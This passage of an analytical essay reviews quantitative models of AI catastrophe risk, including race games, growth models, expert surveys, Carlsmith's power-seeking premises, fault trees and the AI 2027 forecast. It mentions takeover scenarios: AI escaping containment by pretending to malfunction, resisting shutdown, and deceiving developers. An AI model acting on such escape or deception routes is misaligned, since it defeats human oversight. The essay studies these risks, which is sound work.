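The values of b in the example are invented. Several researchers have tried to derive from competitors' goals and knowledge how much they cut corners, and the results show how easily the effect of more information can change sign.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners on safety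 when µ is small.

In a Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival with the same safety level s is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). More teams (n) or more enmity (e) therefore mean less safety, and a bigger role for capability (µ) means more.

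When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and picks a safety level of s. To draw level, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Winning at that safety level is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the runner-up gains nothing by catching up if s is at or below Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times in five.

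Between these cases are teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', which is probably the closest to how AI companies are placed. A law that makes capabilities public moves them into the public case. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the equations of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Each team knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
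|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% |

Publishing capabilities cuts the risk by 14 percentage points when µ is 1 and doubles it when µ is 3. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a disaster requires the winner, and therefore every team, to be weak. This becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, a disaster requires only that the top two teams have similar capabilities, and the chance of this falls more slowly.

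According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases the more teams know about each other. The equations don't support that general claim, as the first row of the table shows, and the paper notes the exception later. They do support the claim that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other or themselves. With the settings in the table, the risk from such teams would be zero in every row. But a law can't remove a company's knowledge of how good its own engineers are.

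Adding teams can also raise or lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when µ is 5, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. A government that encourages AI companies to merge could therefore raise or lower the risk. However, less enmity and a bigger role for skill always lower the risk in the model, so someone who accepts the set-up can recommend building trust between rivals without estimating µ or e.

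In the model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace this with a race between two states in which luck also counts. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead is worth. State i, with a performance of kᵢ, beats state j with probability

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)),

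where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and has nothing to do with enmity. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and more than 99% if m is 10.

They found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposite effects. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. In their model, the first effect is larger unless decisiveness is high, so public information is usually safer than private information. In the race for the atomic bomb, for example, American scientists hurried partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

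Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. Someone who thinks companies will reach superintelligence by making current models larger should therefore be more afraid of published capabilities than someone who thinks it will take unpredictable breakthroughs. They might never discover why they disagree by arguing about transparency.

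Other models add other conditions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the state that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that, in this model, a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a wider public lead never makes the leader less safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence, from people playing such games, that falling behind leads to less safe development. If companies behave like the participants, a law that reveals to a company that it is behind could be dangerous, but players in an idealised race don't have regulators, customers or reputations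 to think about.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) concerns a different kind of information, whether a rival has stopped. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, firms in its model prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first. A disclosure law that let companies verify that a rival had paused might therefore lower the risk, even if disclosing how capable each company is would raise it.

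A model of this kind can also depend on a probability that it doesn't model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model assumes that a country either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A government that put the risk of racing at 1% would presumably find a moratorium less attractive. The argument therefore can't persuade anyone who rejects the 15%, though it still shows what follows from accepting it.

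### Whether faster progress raises the risk

Many people in AI safety want to slow AI development. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines whether slowing technology in general would make an existential catastrophe less likely. In its models, the answer depends on where the danger comes from.

*State risk* comes from having a technology, as with nuclear arsenals ready for use. Suppose humanity spends 50 years at a dangerous level of technology, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, before it invents something that removes the danger. Its total risk is about 10%. If it develops twice as fast, it spends 25 years there, and the total risk is about 5%. If it stops at the dangerous level for good, a catastrophe is certain eventually. Faster progress never raises the total risk in this simple model, though it may raise the risk in the next few years.

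*Transition risk* comes from developing a technology, as when an experiment goes wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the danger at any moment depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (the Greek letter zeta). Going faster shortens the time that humanity takes to get through a given stretch of technology, so the total risk over that stretch is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

With a total risk of 10% at the current speed, doubling the speed lowers the risk to about 7% if ζ is 0.5, leaves it at 10% if ζ is 1, and raises it to about 19% if ζ is 2. When ζ is 1, two experiments are equally risky whether scientists do them together or one after the other. When ζ is above 1, doing them together is riskier. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down so that researchers can learn from each system before the next one appears is in effect claiming that ζ is above 1. Few people in the debate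 put it that way, but this claim is much easier to examine than "faster is more dangerous".

Government policy changes the threshold. Richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who makes that trade-off as well as possible. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below

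1 + β/(γ − 1).

Here β measures how steeply the danger falls when people give up consumption, and γ, which must be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If both are 2, the threshold rises from 1 to 3, and acceleration looks much safer. This result depends partly on assuming that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. That is realistic for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory needs to buy for itself.

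In one of their own examples, the danger is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks as safety policies improve, and those policies arrive on a fixed schedule however fast technology moves. If the factor falls with the inverse square of time and technology grows as the square root of time, the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If technology instead grows as time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. The effect of acceleration therefore depends partly on whether safety work speeds up when AI does.

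Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result for state risk concerns a balanced acceleration, which brings forward vaccines and engineered viruses alike, so it has little bearing on a proposal to slow AI while other research continues. They also say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers the risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

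The most doubtful part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is its single planner, who has no rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of a 2019 draft, a commenter objected that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Armstrong and colleagues model rivals but leave out economic growth. A government deciding on an AI slowdown has to deal with both rivalry and growth, and it can't simply add the two models' results together, because rivalry may undo the wealth effect that makes growth look safe.

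Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised the paper in December 2025. The 2024 version concluded that people who care only about avoiding an existential catastrophe should often welcome technological advances. According to the new abstract, the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", which leaves more room for growth to be too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary, quotes the revision's explanation. If the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth raises the transition risk, and the safest growth rate may be finite. That rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. Two people can accept this framework and still disagree about whether current growth is above or below the safest rate.

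### Attempts to find the cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagree about AI risk to look for their cruxes together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI risk. The concerned group was eleven experts whom the project's funder and other effective altruists had recommended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds.

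The sceptics and the concerned participants barely converged. The median sceptic's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some concerned participants lowered their figures for reasons that had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six who lowered theirs said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

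The strength of a crux depends on how likely each answer is and how far it would move a person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25% who thinks a certain event is 20% likely. He would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by likelihood, these average 25%, but he would learn a good deal either way. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. In expectation, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or about 5%.

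The two groups agreed about quite a lot. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans on more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The longer period and the broader definition, which included the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing as well as extinction, may each explain part of this agreement. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A model therefore needs a dated outcome, because the groups' views look similar over a thousand years but very different over eighty.

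Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while concerned participants started from the fact that humans had wiped out many large animals when they arrived. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

However, the project looked for cruxes about the probability of catastrophe, which aren't necessarily cruxes about what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". In the disclosure example, if both groups accepted the arrows and thought that hurrying would raise the chance of a flaw by a tenth, the law would lower everyone's estimate of the risk by 12%. That is 2.4 percentage points for someone at 20% and less than 0.015 points for someone at 0.12%.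 The groups would agree on the sign of the effect but disagree about what the law was worth. The project didn't mainly ask participants about such links, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed on them.

To look for disagreement among AI researchers, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people a survey about specific beliefs. He received 111 responses, two-thirds from academics and about 9% from AI safety researchers. The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls the view of AI as a controllable tool, tended to think that future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off if they behaved badly, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People in the second thought that advanced systems would develop drives to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry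 about catastrophe.

Some of these beliefs correspond to links in a causal model. The belief about whether people can turn off a misbehaving system corresponds closely to the last number in the first section's toy model, the chance that humans never regain control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that people can always turn AI off, and academics averaged 2.93. A measure that improves emergency shutdown would appeal most to people with views between the extremes. It would look nearly pointless to someone who thinks shutdown always works already, and perhaps also to someone who thinks it can never work against an advanced system.

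Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term well were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

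These figures have the same weakness as the barometer. People who know the safety literature may worry because they have read it, or they may have read it because they were already worried. Field ran a small experiment that could distinguish the two, randomly assigning respondents one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had any effect. A five-minute passage is a weak test of what a year of reading would do, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the views of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project. They had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's case, but their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points.

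Field's sample may also overrepresent people already interested in AI safety, since the response rate was about 10%. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. So the clusters are more believable than the percentages in them.

### When a bet would do as well

People who disagree about a number can often bet on it instead of building a model. If two colleagues disagree about whether a parliament will pass a disclosure law by the spring, a bet is as good as a model and takes much less work. They will soon learn the answer, the winner can collect, and neither has to explain their reasoning.

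A bet can also replace a model when people agree on everything except one number that will soon become visible. The supporter and the opponent of the disclosure law agree on the 0.2, the 0.5 and the 0.4, and differ only about b. They can't observe b directly, but they might agree that companies in a hurry will spend less time testing their systems before release. They could then bet on whether average testing time will fall by more than a fifth within two years of the law. The loser would have a good reason to change sides. They could hardly have thought of this bet without the model, because a general argument about transparency would not have given them anything to measure.

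The bet must account for the difference between observing and intervening. If the legislature passes the law only because the race is already frantic, testing time may fall for reasons unrelated to publication, and the opponent will win money he hasn't earned. The colleagues could reduce this problem by comparing companies that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't. A government could nearly remove it by first applying the law to a randomly chosen half of the companies, though the other half would still see what those companies published and might hurry too.

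Bets on the catastrophe itself work much worse, and not only because nobody would be left to pay. Such a bet can at most reveal the risk under the policies that governments adopt, but the effect of a policy also depends on the risk under the policies they reject. Bets on earlier events avoid the wait, but people tend to choose events that are easy to settle, which may have little to do with their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants found that near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, although a bookmaker could most easily take bets on those questions.

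## How explicit models of AI risk have performed

Bets on early events have done little to settle disagreements about catastrophe, so several researchers have instead modelled the catastrophe directly. Their models range from a few numbers multiplied together to diagrams with dozens of boxes and hardly any numbers. Nobody can score the models' final probabilities, but readers can check where the inputs came from and whether the result follows from them. One group also published dated predictions, the first of which have come due.

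### A chain of six premises

The most discussed model comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks one kind of catastrophe into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each credence in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

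| Premise | Credence | Carlsmith's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and by expert opinion |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning and awareness help with many tasks, though collections of specialised tools might do instead |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers can't directly control what a system aims at, but testing should reveal many problems |
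| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, though earlier accidents may have warned them |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is still far from total defeat |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He says he hasn't thought about this one very much |

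Multiplying the probabilities for the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit every premise.

He acknowledged that the inputs are rough. His lowest and highest reasonable values gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also noted that he mostly discussed AI risk with people who were already worried about it. The numbers in the table are therefore unmodelled credences, and the model only determines how they combine.

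In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%, but he didn't attach new credences to the premises, so readers can't recompute the new figure. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% would be enough, and would mean that he had become much more pessimistic about making AI safe. Raising the fifth premise to 80% would also be enough, but would mean that he had become much less confident in people's ability to stop a dangerous system. Someone deciding which kind of safety research to fund would want to know which of the two had happened.

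### Asking 42 people instead of one

Bates, a health economist by background, tried to replace Carlsmith's credences with a survey. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) kept Carlsmith's structure with small changes and took its inputs from 42 people who follow the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. They gave a probability for each step, assuming that somebody builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

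Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took a randomly chosen person's answer to the first question, a randomly chosen person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied them. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the *geometric mean of the odds* in these simulations, calculated by averaging the log-odds and converting the average back into a probability.

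Critics objected that this isn't a probability anyone should bet on. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a new AI system has a 1% or a 49% chance of causing a disaster. The ordinary average gives the correct chance of a disaster, 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Someone who trusted the 9% figure would be willing to sell tickets for 15 cents each that pay $1 if there is a disaster, and would lose an average of 10 cents per ticket. The ordinary average of Bates's simulated risks is 9.65%, about six times the headline figure.

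Simulation alone can't lower the estimated risk. When a computer draws each answer independently, the average of the products equals the product of the average answers, however widely the answers vary. The 9.65% is lower than the 18.7% apparently because Bates took the geometric mean of the answers to each question before multiplying. The gap between 18.7% and 1.6% therefore comes from how Bates summarised the numbers, not from any discovery about AI or uncertainty.

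Forecasters often pool several people's probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, and Bates could have done this with the 42 people's own totals. But a simulated risk isn't anybody's forecast, because it combines one person's view of alignment with another person's view of containment. This mixing can also lower the average. If a pessimist gives two steps 90% each and an optimist gives them 10% each, their own totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. When a computer mixes their answers, half of the results are 9%, and the average falls to 25%.

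Bates cares less about the 1.6% than about the spread, and defends this focus with an example. One electrician in a neighbourhood did such bad wiring that the houses he worked on have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the other houses have about a 1% chance. An owner who thinks only of the average will buy expensive insurance, but one who understands the spread will first find out who did the wiring, then either relax or sell. Bates wants funders to investigate AI risk in the same way, and found that the most informative question was whether people could still contain a misaligned system once it had some power.

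This is good advice about what to study but a weaker description of the world, because the spread comes from disagreement among 42 people, and a person who answered "10%" may have been wrong. Bates also says the result depends on the model's structure being right, that is, on every step being necessary for a catastrophe.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in such models the *multiple stage fallacy*. A forecaster lists many things that would have to happen for an outcome to occur, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a small number. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. He won the nomination the following year.

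Nate Soares made the same complaint when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and put his own estimate of the risk above 75%. Part of the complaint is that people don't fully assume the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the chance of the later ones. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be very hard or easy, and each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, AI safety is probably hard, so the later steps become more likely. The correct total is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26%.

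Reluctance to state high probabilities also lowers the overall estimate. Someone who never goes above 90% will give at most about 35% to an outcome that requires ten steps and about 12% to one that requires twenty, even if every step is nearly certain. A chain also leaves out routes that skip one of its premises. For example, a company might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if the system had no commercial appeal.

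Carlsmith lists all these problems himself, and as a check he added a version with three premises, which gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, again about 5%. He doubted that this proved much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six. Bates's survey offers a better check because respondents estimated both the overall risk and the individual steps. The average risk was 23.2% when people estimated it directly and 18.7% when it was calculated from the steps. For self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Calculating the risk from the steps therefore lowered it by about a fifth in the whole group and a quarter among the experts. This supports Yudkowsky, but the effect explains very little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 75%.

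Soares also argues that it is the good outcome, not ruin, that needs many things to go right. Somebody has to solve the technical problem, the company that builds the system has to use the solution, and the rest of the world has to let it. If each step has an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of a good outcome is 12.5% and the chance of ruin is 87.5%. So the same bias can make a pessimist too pessimistic. Combining the steps into a single question doesn't avoid the problem because, as Carlsmith points out, a short argument can contain several unstated conditions that all have to hold. Forecasters can check for the bias by estimating the chances of ruin and of a good outcome separately, using a different list of steps for each, and seeing whether the two add up to 100%.

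### Trees without numbers

Other researchers have put more effort into the structure than into the numbers. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree like the ones that nuclear engineers use for reactors, with a superintelligent AI causing a global catastrophe at the top. Six conditions have to hold for that to happen:

- An AI can in principle improve itself until it becomes superintelligent.
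- People build an AI that can start this process.
- They fail to contain it.
- Their attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Smaller boxes below these show how each could happen. For example, an AI could escape by pretending to malfunction so that its keepers disable the containment.

Barrett and Baum took the structure of their model from published work, mainly Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a survey of proposals by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. They assigned no probabilities because they thought that doing so rigorously would take a lot more research. For example, their diagram includes measures that might reduce the risk, such as review boards for dangerous projects. One measure, encouraging safety research, can act at 30 different places, and its effect may differ at each, so a forecaster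 would need 30 numbers to calculate its total effect.

Barrett and Baum couldn't decide how to connect the boxes in one part of the tree. People might try to make an AI's goals safe before launching it and again while it improves itself. If either attempt is enough, the AI becomes dangerous only when both fail. If both attempts have to succeed, a single failure makes it dangerous. Suppose that each fails 30% of the time, independently. The chance of unsafe goals is then 9% in the first case and 51% in the second. Barrett and Baum marked these junctions "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each possibility. Even odds between the two give a 30% chance of unsafe goals, which is wrong in both cases.

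Their description of containment has a similar problem. They write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the measures for holding a superintelligence fail, but their next sentence describes a case where both fail. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the first version gives a 75% chance that containment fails and the second gives 25%. The second makes more sense, because an AI that becomes superintelligent but stays contained hasn't escaped.

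Modellers also choose which outcome to put at the top of a tree. Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the view, that losing control of the future to an AI isn't itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith gave 95% to the claim that permanent disempowerment is one. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the two models' probabilities, even if both had excellent inputs.

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) did put in some numbers. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, they used the method to compare experts who disagreed on questions such as whether an AI might develop desirable values by itself. The choice of expert had a large effect on the estimated risk and also affected the conclusion about how strongly to confine an AI.

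The most ambitious attempt to model AI risk explicitly is the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR. Its members include Aryeh Englander, who pressed Narayanan and Kapoor on whether restrictions would raise the risk, and David Manheim. The team rebuilt and extended a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the hypotheses on which people in AI safety disagree, using software that can pass probabilities from one box to the next. The new diagram covers how hard it is to build human-level AI, whether progress will jump suddenly, whether a trained system will pursue the goals its developers intended, and which research programmes might prevent a disaster.

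The team's 2022 summary report set out this structure and left most of the numbers for experts to supply later. Bates recommended the survey results only as a stopgap until MTAIR produced better ones. The map is still useful without numbers, because two people can use it to find the box where they disagree. But it has the same problem as Barrett and Baum's tree. A more realistic diagram has more boxes, so it needs more credences, including many on questions that hardly anyone has considered.

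### Inputs fitted to the answer

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner went the other way and used only four numbers. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that they first circulated in 2025, consider *transformative AI*, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They ask whether it arrives within a given period (p₁), whether it then takes over the important decisions (p₂), whether its goals are bad for people from the start (p₃), and, if they aren't, whether the AI later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄). Their formula is

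p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

As far as they knew, nobody had asked experts for the four factors, so they started from published p(doom) figures and chose factors that reproduce them. They stress that the factors are only illustrations and aren't the views of the people who gave the totals. The table shows three of these sets. Its last column applies the same formula to the best case, in which AI takes over, has good goals and stays correctable.

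| Fitted to the stated p(doom) of | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Chance of the best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio (20%) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| Dario Amodei (10–25%) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| Elon Musk (10–20%) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

The model can't support any of these totals, because the totals came first. It does show how little we can learn from a total. The p(doom) figures in the first and third sets differ by only four points, but someone who held the third would expect AI to run the world, and probably to run it well, while someone who held the first would give that outcome a 6% probability.

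Fitting a model to a forecast can also misrepresent the reasoning behind it. To match the superforecasters' 0.38%, Growiec and Prettner chose a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives (p₁) and low values for everything after it. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, mostly superforecasters, gave AI a 90% chance of reaching a milestone only somewhat easier than transformative AI by 2100. If p₁ is 0.9, the rest of the formula must equal about 0.4% instead of 1.9%. Forecasters like these are unworried because they trust people to stay in control. News that AI is arriving early should therefore hardly change their minds, but under the fitted values it would raise their p(doom) fivefold.

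Growiec and Prettner mainly ask how much a government acting for all of humanity would pay to remove the risk. They find it would pay a lot even if the risk is small, so this conclusion doesn't depend on any row of the table. It depends more on how they value a much richer future compared with no future.

### A forecast that people could score

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, is different because much of it concerned the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. The scenario's supporting documents include a model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of when AI companies will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the work of their best engineers faster and more cheaply. In the scenario this happens in March 2027. The model doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, but almost any model that does uses a date for such a system as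 an input.

One version of the model extends METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of tasks, in skilled human time, that AI systems can complete with a given reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic considered a constant doubling time for the horizon, and gave a little less than half of their weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that later doublings should be easier because an AI that can do a year's work needs few new skills to do two years' work.

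In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the equations. It mainly criticised this second curve, which reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take at most 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The next table uses that figure and an invented target of tasks that take a skilled person a month of working hours.

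| Time horizon at the start | Months to reach the target, constant doubling time | Months to reach the target, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 | 28 |
| 15 seconds | 69 | 36 |
| 15 billionths of a second | 203 | 45 |

On the second curve, an AI that could do almost nothing today would still reach the target within four years. The data on current systems therefore matter much less than the choice of curve. titotal argued that the authors had given too little reason for that choice and that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly. titotal also found that the formula for how much AI speeds up AI research, when applied to past years, didn't match the authors' own view of the past. titotal objected most to people making major life decisions based on such a model.

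Lifland replied within days. He accepted and corrected several of the errors, but defended faster-than-exponential growth as a serious possibility. He also argued that people who ignore a weak model when making life decisions will rely instead on some other view of the future that nobody has checked so closely.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its old one had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. A change that size within a year supports titotal's warning against relying on the first model. It also supports Lifland, because the group could say which assumption had moved its date, whereas Carlsmith didn't when he doubled his estimate.

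In early 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that quantities such as benchmark scores had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. For instance, they had expected coding agents to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems, but the best published scores that August were about 75%. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, which moves it from March 2027 to about March 2028.

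This is a decent result for a detailed forecast, particularly since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had erred in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median date at publication was also 2028 rather than 2027. But the authors graded themselves, and the measures aren't independent, because a single slow year for AI would lower them all. The grades are also little help in assessing titotal's main complaint, because the two curves are close together during the first few doublings and a year of data can't show which is right. Nor do the grades for 2025 test the later part of the scenario, where AI systems deceive their developers and may take over.

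### The chance that the argument is wrong

A model gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows when it may not be. They were thinking of reports on whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

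P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Together these give a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and the risk if the argument is sound adds almost nothing. The reader's probability should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

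Assuming that only one in a thousand arguments is flawed is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and most flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model built on it and in the calculations. For example, a spacecraft can crash because two teams used different units, even if the theory of gravity is correct. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps, since both would have to fail.

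The same reasoning applies to people who are very sure that AI is safe. Yann LeCun has put the risk below 0.01%. Suppose someone has a good argument that the risk is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument fails and a 5% risk if it does. Their overall estimate should be about 0.06%. To stay near 0.01%, they must be almost certain of the argument or think that the risk is tiny even without it.

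The same problem applies in reverse to extreme pessimists. If a person's argument implies a 95% chance of doom, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk would be 10% if it were, her overall estimate should be 78%.

Ord and colleagues say that the correction hardly matters for moderate risks, and would perhaps change 10% to 10.001%. That is true of a model as reliable as a good physics paper, but models of AI catastrophe are much less reliable. Suppose there is an even chance that Carlsmith's six premises misdescribe the problem. If the risk in that case is 0.1%, his 5% estimate becomes about 2.6%. If it is 30%, his estimate becomes about 17.5%. The inputs to this correction are again unmodelled credences, and they can affect the estimate more than anything in the table of premises.

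### What people have learned from writing models down

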